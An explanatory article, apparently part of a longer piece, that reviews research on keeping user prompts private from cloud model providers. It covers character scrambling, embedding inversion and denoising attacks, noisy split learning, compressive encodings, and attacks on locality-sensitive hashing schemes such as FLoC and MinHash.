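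A mechanism can leak little because it is broken. DP-BART leaked less when its stated ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, although a higher ε means less noise. This happened because its text generator had begun to produce memorised phrases unrelated to the input. When the attacker saw DP-BART's noisy embedding instead of the finished sentence, leakage rose steadily with ε and came close to the maximum. Much of the apparent protection had come from the poor text generator, so a client that sends the embedding itself would not get that protection.

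### Scrambling the letters

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised response to each character. The device keeps a character with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 93) and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. The provider's language model then tries to repair the text before carrying out the task. The idea is that the model can repair common words from their context, while an unusual name remains ambiguous. For example, "Chervy" might arrive as "Ch%r$y", which could also have been Cherry, Charly or Sherry.

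They tested this on 1,304 medical records from the i2b2/UTHealth collection and on 10,000 Enron emails. The table shows how many words in the medical records were restored exactly by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. "Sensitive" means names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers.

| ε per character | Characters kept | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
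| 4 | 37% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7 | 92% | 92.5% | 74.1% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend ε = 5.5 for this model. At that setting, summaries of the scrambled records scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to summaries of the originals. Asking the model to repair its first attempt raised the share of sensitive words it restored to only 19.3 per cent. Full names were harder to restore than single names, and streets were harder than cities.

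At similar levels of protection, scrambling generally gave better summaries than a word-replacement method. Presidio, the masking tool, also gave good summaries, but scrambling has the advantage of not relying on detecting sensitive information.

The formal guarantee is weak. A seven-letter word at ε = 5.5 per letter has a total ε of 38.5, so the protection depends on the attacker being unable to guess rare words. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a patient list or staff directory would make them easier to guess. On average, seven of the ten letters in "Kari Nilsen" would stay unchanged, which is usually enough to find the name on a list of pharmacy managers. The test also counts "Stephenson" as a failure to restore "Stevenson", although a reader who knows the people involved would still recognise the name.

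The method protects the wrong part of the pharmacist's query. "Lithium" often appears near "hands shake", so a language model would often restore it. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini would probably restore more words of every kind. The experiments also cover only summarising. A client who wanted to train a model would upload text in which three in ten ordinary words might be wrong even after repair.

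### Turning embeddings back into text

Split learning sends embeddings instead of words, so its privacy depends on how well an attacker can invert them.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, measured how much text an attacker can recover from two commercial embedding services and an older open model, GTR-base. They used an attack called vec2text, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023:

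1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a model, the inverter, to guess a text from its embedding.
2. The inverter makes a first guess at the hidden text.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target embedding.
4. A second model, the corrector, uses the difference to revise the guess. The attacker repeats this up to five times, stopping early if the guesses stop getting closer.

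The attacker only needs to be able to use the embedding model, not see inside it. Training both models for one of the commercial services took about 61 hours on five graphics cards. The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. Each figure comes from 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
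|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...". They were general questions, not patient records, and the researchers didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or other private details. The pharmacist's query has 126 characters, so an exact match would probably be rarer. But an inexact reconstruction that contained "lithium" and "pharmacist" would be enough for an attacker.

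These rates come from one modest attack and are not an upper limit. In their strongest test, Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. Split learning can also give the attacker more information, because the device usually sends one embedding for every token, whereas the services above compress a whole text into one. If the device runs only the first layer, the provider can match each embedding to the nearest word in the model's vocabulary.

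### Noise on embeddings, and how an attacker removes it

An obvious defence is to add random noise to the embedding before sending it. Earlier research found that normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 in each coordinate badly disrupted vec2text but hardly affected ordinary uses of the embedding. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the noise vector has a typical length of 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28.

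The noise defeats the corrector in particular. If the provider's interface adds noise to every embedding, the embeddings of the attacker's guesses are noisy too. The corrector then compares two noisy embeddings, and their difference contains noise with a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the true difference shrinks until most of what the corrector measures is noise.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes much of the noise before inverting the embeddings. The attacker sees only noisy embeddings and knows that the noise is normally distributed. If the noise's standard deviation, σ, is unknown, the attacker can estimate it to within about 1 per cent by embedding one text ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

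The difficult step is training a denoiser without any clean embeddings to aim for. The researchers used a formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If y is the noisy embedding, h(y) the denoiser's output and m the number of coordinates, the expected squared error equals the expected value of:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² × div h(y) − mσ²

The term div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. If a denoiser returned its input unchanged, div h(y) would be m and the formula would give mσ², the expected squared length of the noise. Training can therefore reduce the true error using only the noisy embeddings and σ. The attacker then trains the inverter and corrector on the denoised embeddings, and also denoises the embedding of each new guess.

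The scores below are BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original. GTE-base is another open embedding model.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vec2text on noisy embeddings | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Denoising first | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Vec2text with no noise to overcome | 0.63 | 0.44 |

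On medical exam questions, which were not in the attack's training data, denoising raised the GTR-base score from 0.17 to 0.49. The attack still scored 0.40 on the main test when the noise was doubled.

The noise was too small to provide a useful DP guarantee, so this doesn't contradict the rule that no amount of processing can weaken one. Two embeddings of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, or 200 times σ, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 20,000. The defence had worked only because earlier attackers ignored the noise. Enough noise to give a small ε would also stop the denoiser, but it would obscure the meaning that the provider needs for training.

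### Split learning with noise

Designers of split-learning schemes try to get more protection from less noise. *SAP* (Split-and-Privatize, 2025) has the device run the model's first layers and add metric-DP noise to their output, with less noise on the tokens that contribute most to the task. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, *SAP* reports a 65 per cent improvement in measured privacy for a 1 per cent loss of performance.

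PrivTune, by Liu and colleagues, also varies the noise by token, but it first calculates a direction to push each embedding so that the token looks less like its nearest neighbours and more like tokens a few steps further away. The device then adds random noise centred on that push.

Liu and colleagues compared their scheme with several others. The costs below are for one pass through SST with Llama-3, an open model with eight billion weights.

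| Scheme | What the device does | Memory | Data exchanged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Forward | Runs the first layers and adds noise to meet ordinary DP | 15.2 GB | 2.0 GB | 867 s |
| Split-and-Privatize | Runs the first layers and adds metric-DP noise, less on important tokens | 14.7 GB | 2.0 GB | 668 s |
| ScaleOT | Trains an adapter against a compressed copy of the provider's model, without noise | 31.5 GB | 4.4 GB | 1,416 s |
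| PrivTune | Runs the first layers, pushes each embedding and adds noise around the push | 6.8 GB | 2.0 GB | 512 s |

In PrivTune's best-known result, which used the smaller model RoBERTa on SST, the noise cut the success rate of embedding inversion to about 10 per cent and lowered performance by 3.33 per cent, to an accuracy of 92.5 per cent. ScaleOT and PrivTune had similar accuracy on financial news, but attackers inferred private attributes about half the time from ScaleOT and 10 per cent of the time from PrivTune. When the model had to write text, the older noise-based schemes produced answers with almost no overlap with the correct ones, whereas PrivTune with Llama-3 scored 60 out of 100 on one question-answering set.

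The trade-off was less favourable for Llama-3 on SST, with three layers on the device:

| ε | Inversion success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.6% | 96.3% |
| 80 | 51.4% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

Running more layers on the device makes inversion harder even without noise. With five layers instead of three, inversion success fell from 82.6 to 52.1 per cent, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

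Tests on film reviews make schemes that add the least noise to the most important tokens look better than they are, because the words that decide whether a review is positive, such as "dull" or "wonderful", are rarely private. But in the pharmacist's query, the word that matters most to the answer is "lithium", so a scheme that works as intended would give it the least noise.

Varying the noise also weakens the formal guarantee. For each pair of words, metric DP requires a fixed limit on how much more likely one word is than the other to produce any given noisy embedding. If "lithium" gets a narrow spread of noise and "manager" a wide one, an embedding very far from both is much more likely to have come from "manager", and the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as the distance increases.

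### What if the provider knows the method?

The 10 per cent figure depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that the device's method of adding noise stays secret. The method is hard to keep secret because the scheme is published and a provider offering it would probably supply the software. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the secret key or, in DP, the random numbers.

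A provider that knew the method could run it on public text and train an inverter on the resulting pairs of noisy embeddings and true words. Liu and colleagues tested six existing attacks, but none designed for PrivTune's noise. Wang and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain by accounting for known noise, but their figures don't carry over directly because PrivTune's noise has a different shape and applies to each token instead of a whole text. An informed provider's success rate against PrivTune is therefore unknown, and 10 per cent is best read as a minimum.

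PrivTune also leaves the provider another way to learn the text. The labels, or correct outputs, stay on the device, so the provider sends the model's predictions there and the device returns the gradient of the error with respect to those predictions. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for language models, the gradient for each possible next token is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it is the correct token. Only the correct token therefore has a negative gradient.

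For film reviews, this reveals whether the label was "positive" or "negative". For a chatbot, the correct outputs are the words of the example answer. If the employer's file pairs the pharmacist's query with "You could tell Kari that tremor is a common side effect", the provider could read that sentence from the gradients, one token at a time. Noise on the query's embeddings would not prevent this, so the device would also have to protect the gradients or run the model's last layers.

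### Can a compressed encoding do without noise?

Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, argues in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) that noise is unnecessary if the client compresses its data enough. In the paper's system, VEIL, the client trains an encoder to reduce each record to a few numbers that help predict a chosen label. Only these numbers go to the cloud, where the provider trains a model on them.

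In one test, the encoder reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to two numbers. A simple classifier trained on those two numbers was right 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent when trained on the raw pixels. The encoder's own training can explain the improvement. It is a neural network that learned from the raw images and their labels, so the client had already done most of the training and the provider's classifier only had to separate ten clusters of points.

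The privacy claim depends on a theorem that any continuous function from a space with many dimensions to one with fewer must map some different points in an open region to the same code. The function therefore has no exact inverse, and Samuelson concludes that reconstruction is logically impossible.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the codes are private. An encoder that took 100 numbers from a medical record, deleted 99 and sent the lithium dose unchanged would satisfy the theorem. Nobody could reconstruct the full record, yet the provider would learn the dose. An attacker also needs only a good guess at the most likely input, not an exact inverse.

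The proof also assumes that the data vary freely in every dimension, with no simpler pattern known to the attacker. Text doesn't meet this assumption. There are only finitely many sentences of a given length, so a continuous function can give each one a different code, even if the code is a single number. Ordinary language also follows strong patterns, which is why vec2text works as well as it does.

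Samuelson's second assumption gives more real protection, because the encoder stays with the client and the provider can't test its guesses by encoding them, the way vec2text does. But attackers have broken earlier schemes that also kept secrets. InstaHide mixed each private image with others and randomly flipped the signs of its pixels. NeuraCrypt passed medical images through a neural network with secret random weights. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published attacks that recovered recognisable images from InstaHide's public challenge and matched every encoded image in the NeuraCrypt designers' challenge to its original. They also proved that no such encoding can meet a strict definition of privacy and still let an ordinary algorithm learn from the encoded data.

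VEIL discards far more information than either scheme, so these attacks don't prove that it is broken. Samuelson also ran simulated attacks to support the claim, but a better attack might still succeed. Even if the encoding is safe, it suits only a narrow kind of training. A few numbers chosen to predict one label might let a provider sort queries by topic, but they don't contain enough information to teach a chatbot to answer those queries.

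### Noise that averages out

Noise is also less effective when the client sends the same fact more than once. Averaging n independent noisy copies of a number divides the noise by √n, so 16 copies leave a quarter of it. Repetition weakens the protection of words too. With the five candidates above and ε = 2, sixteen queries about lithium would contain "lithium" about six times on average and "valproate" about four times, so the provider could guess the true word by counting which appears most often.

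*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with invented small firms that repeatedly ask a cloud model about the same prices and costs. Real firms keep their costs secret, and the researchers needed the true figures to check the attacker's estimates. The attacker knew how the queries were disguised and had typical figures for each industry. An attack succeeded if it estimated a product's profit margin to within 5 percentage points. Guessing from the industry figures alone achieved this 20 per cent of the time.

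One disguise, Preempt, adds noise based on metric DP to each number. At ε = 2, the attacker succeeded 18.9 per cent of the time after one query, no better than guessing, but 51.1 per cent of the time after 16 queries with fresh noise. Another used a secret map to replace numbers while keeping their order. With a new map for each query, the attacker's success rate rose from 25.0 to 59.4 per cent. Leakage still grew for most of the disguises when the true figures drifted by up to 5 per cent between queries.

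Preempt's released code doesn't guarantee the privacy limit that composition should give, which is a total ε of 32 for 16 releases at ε = 2. The code chooses the range of possible outputs based on the private number, so it can output 2 if the true value is 99 but not if it is 100.

Reusing the same secret almost stopped the attacker's success rate from growing. For a more powerful attacker, sixteen queries raised the success rate by 30.0 percentage points under new maps, compared with 0.6 points under one reused map. Google's RAPPOR, which collects statistics from web browsers, similarly stores one noisy answer for each value and reuses it.

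This matters for split learning because training usually goes through the same examples several times. If the device adds fresh noise on each pass, the provider can average the copies of each embedding. With PrivTune, averaging would leave the original embedding plus the calculated push. Liu and colleagues themselves describe a fixed push without randomness as vulnerable to reverse engineering. A device could avoid this by adding noise once and sending the same noisy embedding on every pass, provided the layers it runs don't change during training.

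A device that rewrites words could likewise choose one false replacement for "lithium" and reuse it. This would link the pharmacist's queries, as a consistent placeholder does, but the damage to training would be worse. If the replacement is "sertraline", the model will learn facts about lithium as if they were about sertraline. The device must also recognise when two queries contain the same fact. If the pharmacist writes "my mood stabiliser" next time, a table of single words won't connect the phrase to lithium, and the provider will get a second, independent clue.

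## Can a service train on similarity-preserving hashes instead of text?

Hashing turns a text of any length into a short code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to get the text. A client could therefore upload codes instead of queries, as long as a model can still learn from them. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) preserves a text's similarity to other texts, which can give a model something to learn from but also helps an attacker work out what the text was.

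### Ordinary hashing and guessed words

Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 produce unrelated-looking codes for similar inputs. Changing "Nilsen" to "Nielsen" changes about half of the code's 256 bits. A provider could therefore spot identical uploads but not similar ones, and a model couldn't learn that two questions about lithium and tremor are related.

These codes don't hide short or predictable inputs, because anyone can run a dictionary attack by hashing guesses and looking for a match. A Norwegian identity number has eleven digits, so there are at most 100 billion of them, and one modern graphics card can hash them all within a minute. The attack fails against the pharmacist's whole query, since nobody would guess it exactly, but it works if the client hashes each word separately.

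Some software works with hashed words. *Hash the Universe* (Fletcher, Roegiest and Hudek, 2025) describes a commercial product that learns to find particular clauses in contracts. The product stores what it learns in a table that maps the hash of each word or phrase to a set of weights. Anyone who has the model and knows the hashing method can hash a guessed word and check whether the hash is in the table.

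Hashing also doesn't stop the model's answers from leaking information about its training data. Fletcher and colleagues gave a model that finds governing-law clauses 50 fragments, each made up of "The laws of the State of" and a different US state. The model flagged the fragments for four of the eight states in its training documents, but for only three of the other 42. This difference is a clue to where the model's owner does business.

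They repaired this with DP, which made the words in the training documents hard to tell apart from all other possible words. The repaired model picked out none of the 50 fragments. With ε = 0.06 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each term, recall fell by an average of 1 per cent and precision didn't change. As with DP-SGD, whoever trains the model still reads the documents.

### How locality-sensitive hashing works

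Abouelenein and Torki (2026), in *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference*, give the usual definition of LSH. A family of hash functions is (r₁, r₂, p₁, p₂)-sensitive if, for any inputs x and y and a function h drawn at random from the family:

if d(x, y) ≤ r₁, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≥ p₁

if d(x, y) ≥ r₂, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ p₂

Here d is the distance between the inputs, r₁ is smaller than r₂, and p₁ is larger than p₂.

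SimHash, which Moses Charikar proposed in 2002, is a similarity-preserving hash for embeddings. To compute one bit of the hash, the device draws a list of random numbers, r, as long as the embedding, x. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Geometrically, r defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the space of embeddings in half, and the bit records which side x is on.

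Two texts get different bits only if the hyperplane passes between their embeddings. Suppose the angle between the embeddings is θ, and picture the flat plane that contains them both. The hyperplane cuts this plane along a line through the origin, and the line is equally likely to point in any direction. Turning the line through half a circle, or π radians, covers every possibility, and it separates the embeddings for θ of those radians. Therefore:

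Pr[same bit] = 1 − θ/π

One bit says little, so the device uses K hyperplanes and joins the bits into a K-bit code. All texts with the same code form a bucket. Longer codes keep unrelated texts apart, but they also separate many similar ones. To compensate, the device repeats the process with L independent sets of hyperplanes, called tables, and counts two texts as similar if they share a bucket in at least one table:

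Pr[share a bucket] = 1 − (1 − (1 − θ/π)ᴷ)ᴸ

| Angle between texts | Same bit | Same 8-bit code | Share a bucket in 10 tables, 8-bit codes | Share a bucket in 10 tables, 16-bit codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 30° | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 60° | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 90° (unrelated) | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, compares sets, such as the words in two queries. A hash function gives every word a number, and the code is the lowest number in the set. Two sets A and B get the same code with probability:

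|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is because the word with the lowest number is equally likely to be any word in the two sets combined, and the codes match only if both sets contain it. "Does lithium cause tremor" and "Can lithium cause tremor" share three of their five distinct words, so their codes match 60 per cent of the time. In practice, software uses many hash functions and counts the matches.

### What a provider can do with codes

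A provider that receives only codes can group queries by subject and remove near-duplicates. Google's search crawler used SimHash to find web pages that were almost the same, as Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) mention in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*

Codes can also help identify which examples are worth training on. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for data marketplaces that splits a buyer's payment according to how much each example helps a classifier. The standard method measures the distance from every training example to every test example, whereas this system counts how many examples share a SimHash bucket. On 12 datasets, it came within 0.033 of the standard method on AUROC, a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The result shows that codes are useful for this task, but it doesn't test whether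 they protect privacy, because the marketplace operator receives the raw data and hashes it.

If the client uploads a label with each code, the provider can classify new texts by taking the most common label in the matching buckets. Abouelenein and Torki tested this on seven text-classification tasks, and their method came within 2.0 percentage points of one that uses the full embeddings, even with some noise added.

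Search results show more clearly how much meaning the codes lose. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched five document collections and measured what share of the relevant documents appeared in the first 500 results. Searches with full embeddings found about 80 per cent of them on average, while searches with 256-bit SimHash codes found 37 per cent. Learned codes of the same length, which come from a neural network instead of random hyperplanes, raised this to 72 per cent.

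None of this can teach a model to write, because an upload of codes contains no words for it to predict.

The provider could still use the codes to choose other text for training. For example, it could hash public medical articles and train on those that fall into the client's fullest buckets. The chatbot might then improve on the client's subjects without the client uploading any text. But to do this, the provider must be able to hash any text it chooses, so it could also hash guesses about what the client wrote and compare them with the client's codes.

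### Guessing a text from its code

Because LSH gives similar texts similar codes, an attacker can tell when a guess is almost right and improve it step by step, which an ordinary hash doesn't allow. For example, the provider could start with "a pharmacist asks about side effects", hash many variations, keep those that match the most bits and vary them again. Longer codes are more useful but leak more. Turati and colleagues argue that any code that can measure similarity must also contain a fingerprint of the input.

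Very short codes offer some protection because many queries share them. If 10,000 queries were spread evenly over the 256 possible 8-bit codes, about 39 queries would share each code, which is a kind of k-anonymity. Using ten hash tables removes this protection, because the client then sends 80 bits per query and almost every query has a unique combination.

The provider can also use those 80 bits to measure how close a guess is to the query. If 13 bits differ, the angle between the two is about 29°, plus or minus roughly 7°.

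### Reconstructing histories from Google's FLoC

In 2021 Google tested Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), a system meant to let advertisers target groups instead of individuals. The browser gave each website a list of random numbers, added up the lists for all the sites a user had visited that week, and kept the sign of each total as one bit of a 50-bit SimHash code. A server grouped users whose codes began with the same bits into a cohort, and websites saw only the cohort's identifier. The server split a cohort in two whenever both halves would still meet a minimum size. In the trial, prefixes of 13 to 20 bits produced about 33,000 cohorts of at least 2,000 users each.

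Turati and colleagues showed how to find a set of websites that produces a given code. The attacker starts with a list of candidate sites and sets xᵢ to 1 to include site i, or 0 to leave it out. Let ηᵢⱼ be the random number that site i contributes to bit j, and zⱼ the value that bit should have. A solver finds the largest set that satisfies the following for every j:

(2zⱼ − 1) × Σᵢ ηᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ 0

The factor 2zⱼ − 1 is 1 if the bit should be 1 and −1 if it should be 0, so the rule gives every total the right sign. This is an integer program because each xᵢ must be a whole number. The table shows how often this method found a solution from lists of up to 32 items.

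| Code length | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 100% | 0.5 s |
| 10 bits | 95% | 2.0 s |
| 15 bits | 64% | 5.0 s |
| 20 bits | 34% | 5.9 s |
| 25 bits | 11% | 12.8 s |

Many different histories produce the same short code, so a history that matches a user's code isn't necessarily their real one. But an attacker can use it to create a fake user, which the server can't distinguish from a real one because it receives only codes. By adding fake users to someone's cohort, the attacker can make the server split it, which reveals another bit of that person's code. After enough splits, the person's cohort consists almost entirely of fake users, and the minimum cohort size no longer protects them.

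To make the guesses more realistic, the researchers trained a neural network on 120,000 real histories to generate new ones. The integer program then cut each generated history down to a subset with the target's code. They had no public browsing data, so they used lists of films from the rating site MovieLens, as Google had done in its evaluation. They report recovering at least 10 per cent of the history for about 30 per cent of users.

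Most of this success came from knowing which films people tend to watch together, and the codes contributed less than the figure suggests. A network that never saw the codes generated the starting lists, which had about 27 films on average, 9 per cent of them in the target's real history. After an integer program applied the 15-bit code, about 15 films remained, of which 12 per cent were right. When the starting lists were random, only about 1 per cent were right. The figure also comes from many reconstructions of only five people's histories.

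Several codes from the same device reveal more than one does. FLoC, which Google has since abandoned, calculated a new code every week. Turati and colleagues cite a study by Alex Berke and Dan Calacci in which four weeks of cohort identifiers were enough to single out 95 per cent of devices.

### Testing one word at a time with MinHash

MinHash Hierarchy is a system for studying traffic without tracking individual vehicles. Roadside checkpoints hash the identifier of every passing vehicle with many hash functions and store only the lowest value for each function. Turati and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the functions can hash a vehicle's identifier and compare the results with a checkpoint's stored values:

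- If any of the vehicle's values is lower than the stored one, the vehicle didn't pass, because its value would have replaced the stored one.
- If none is lower and at least one is equal, the vehicle almost certainly passed.
- If all are higher, the vehicle may have passed.

A simulation of this attack used 30,000 taxi journeys in Porto, 7,744 checkpoints and 200 hash functions. A journey passed 26 checkpoints on average, and the attack narrowed the possible checkpoints to about 806, or a tenth of the area. Stronger hash functions wouldn't have helped, because an attacker could hash every vehicle's identifier in advance.

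Turati and colleagues disproved the designers' claim that the system satisfied differential privacy. If one vehicle has the lowest value at a checkpoint, removing it from the data changes the probability that the checkpoint stores the vehicle's value from one to zero, which differential privacy doesn't allow for any ε.

The same comparison would expose the words in a text query. The pharmacist's query contains 19 different words. If the client uploaded its MinHash codes for 200 functions, each word would have the lowest hash value for about ten of them, and the chance that a particular word never had the lowest value would be about 1 in 50,000. A provider that hashed a dictionary and a list of names could therefore recover almost every word, including "lithium" and "Nilsen", but not the word order. Even with ten functions, it would recover about eight of the 19 words.

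### Do secret hyperplanes help?

A provider can't hash guesses if the client keeps the hash function secret. *Locality Sensitive Hashing with Extended Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, Kawamoto and Murakami, 2020) gives an example in which someone has rated film A, film B or both, and a device hashes this into one bit with a random hyperplane. If nobody else knows the hyperplane, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in all three cases, so it reveals nothing. If the device publishes the hyperplane, there is a 50 per cent chance that the hyperplane separates one case from the other two, and the bit may then show exactly which films the person rated.

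But a single bit from an unknown hyperplane is also useless to the provider. To make queries comparable, the client has to hash them all with the same hyperplanes, which lets the provider estimate the angle between any two queries' embeddings. If the provider learns the text of one query, it can tell which others are similar. If it learns the text of several thousand, it can probably work out the hyperplanes too, because each hash bit tells it which side of a hyperplane a known embedding is on, and fitting a boundary to such examples is a routine machine learning task.

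The secret is even harder to keep if several clients share it, as they must for the provider to train on their codes together. *MLQENABLER* (Zhou, Chen and Lei, 2026) proposes such a scheme for images, with a secret neural network instead of hyperplanes. A trusted server gives the network to every authorised client, the clients scramble their images with it, and the provider trains classifiers on the scrambled images. The provider also receives each image's category unscrambled.

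Zhou and colleagues claim only that this protects the images "to some extent", and they leave text for later work. To create the secret network, they also train a second network that reconstructs the original images from the scrambled ones. The scrambled images therefore still contain most of the originals' content, and a provider that obtained one client's copy of the secret network could train its own network to recover that content.

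Hiding how a hash function works gives little protection if others can still use it. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can only submit images to a learned hash function and see the codes it returns. By grouping the codes of public images and using them to steer an image generator, the researchers produced realistic pictures resembling the private images used to train the function. The pictures were not reconstructions of particular uploads.

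Each client could have its own hyperplanes, as in *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (Rabbani, Bornstein and Huang, 2023), which uses LSH to speed up training. The device hashes each input and runs only the parts of the model whose weights have a matching code. In an earlier system, the server supplied the hash functions and received the codes. Rabbani and colleagues consider that arrangement open to attack by an honest-but-curious server. In their system, each device creates its own hash tables and does its own training.

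A provider that trains on uploaded codes needs to compare them, but if each client uses separate hyperplanes, the provider can't compare one client's codes with another's or with public text. It could still group the queries within one client's file, though the client could do that itself with little extra computation because it has already computed the embeddings to make the codes.

### Flipping bits of the code

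If the hash function is likely to become known, the client needs protection that doesn't depend on keeping it secret. Fernandes and colleagues apply randomised response to each bit of a SimHash code. The client keeps each bit with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. If the codes of two texts differ in m bits, seeing the upload can change the provider's odds between them by a factor of at most e^(mε). As with metric DP, similar texts are the hardest to tell apart.

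In one example from Fernandes and colleagues, the device flips about 27 per cent of the bits in a 20-bit code, which corresponds to an ε of about 1 per bit. Two inputs 9° apart differ in one bit on average, but some sets of hyperplanes can separate them by more bits. Fernandes and colleagues therefore give such a pair a total ε of 5, with a 1 per cent chance that the true loss is higher, which is a very large δ. For inputs whose codes differ in every bit, the total ε is 20.

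Another method adds noise to the input and then hashes it. This gives a firmer privacy guarantee, because hashing is post-processing and can't weaken it. However, bit-flipping worked better for inputs of 100 or more numbers, and text embeddings usually have hundreds.

Both methods were tested on matching people who rated similar films or visited similar places, but no model was trained on the codes. With a total ε of about 5, bit-flipping found much closer matches than random codes did.

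A privacy guarantee for one code doesn't automatically cover a collection of codes. Turati and colleagues raise this problem with private versions of MinHash, which protect each checkpoint's values separately, although the traffic system combines values from many checkpoints. A client that uploads ten codes per query has the same problem and must divide its privacy budget among them.

### Adding noise to bucket counts

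Abouelenein and Torki add noise to the number of examples in each bucket instead of to the codes. Their method produces a datastore that can classify new texts:

1. The builder hashes each labelled example into one bucket in each of T tables.
2. For every bucket, it counts how many examples have each label.
3. It adds random noise to every count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale T/ε. The scale includes T because one example changes one count in each table.
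4. To classify a new text, a user hashes it, adds up the counts in the matching buckets and chooses the label with the highest total.

Empty buckets get noise too, because otherwise anyone whose text landed in an empty bucket would know it wasn't among the examples. With four tables and ε = 5, the noise scale is 0.8, so the noise changes a count by less than one on average.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy on the seven tasks, compared with a method that uses neither hashing nor noise. It also shows how often, on one task, an attacker correctly judged whether a text was among the examples. Guessing would be right half the time.

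| ε | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attacker correct |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 70.2% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 57.2% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 53.6% |
| 1 | 5.0 | – |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | – |

Without noise, hashing and counting weren't enough to hide who was in the data. The attacker saw only the hyperplanes and the bucket counts but still did much better than chance.

The loss varies widely between tasks. At ε = 1, accuracy in sorting questions into six types fell from 94.4 to 74.4 per cent, while accuracy on film reviews didn't fall at all. Longer codes can increase the loss because they leave fewer examples in each bucket, so the noise overwhelms the counts. On the question-sorting task at ε = 1, accuracy was 77.6 per cent with 16-bit codes and 66.8 per cent with 48-bit codes.

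The privacy guarantee covers one example. Because this is central differential privacy, a client that wanted to keep its queries from the provider would have to build the datastore itself and upload only the noisy counts.

For the pharmacist's employer, this would be enough for a provider to sort incoming questions by topic. Abouelenein and Torki suggest extending the method to predict words, but they haven't tried it. Predicting words would be much harder, because the builder would have to spread the examples over tens of thousands of possible next words instead of at most 14 labels.

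### Randomised codes in a search system

Hua and colleagues combine learned codes with noise and encryption. Their system lets people search a provider's documents without showing it their query:

1. The user's device calculates a 256-bit learned code, randomly changing the direction of the underlying vector before it takes the signs.
2. The provider finds the documents with the closest codes, typically a few thousand at most.
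3. The device sends the exact embedding in encrypted form. The provider scores the documents against it using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it.
4. The device decrypts the scores and fetches the best documents without revealing which ones it chose.

The researchers measured what an attacker could recover from three versions of the same texts. In one attack, a language model guessed texts and repeatedly refined the guesses closest to the target. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was very close to the original's. In another attack, they trained a model to write out the text directly and scored how many words it got right on a scale from 0 to 1.

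| What the attacker sees | Successful searches | Word overlap when generating directly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 92% | 0.55 |
| Learned code without noise | 59% | 0.37 |
| Learned code with noise, ε = 64 | 25% | 0.24 |

For a text about a US foundation that promotes high school bowling, the search attack recovered the foundation's subject and non-profit status from the raw embedding, but produced a sentence about a bank from the code without noise.

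The 59 per cent success rate shows that compressing an embedding to 256 bits isn't enough to hide the text. Noise helps a good deal in these tests, but its formal guarantee is very weak. The ε of 64 applies to vectors only about 7° apart, and e⁶⁴ is roughly 6 × 10²⁷.

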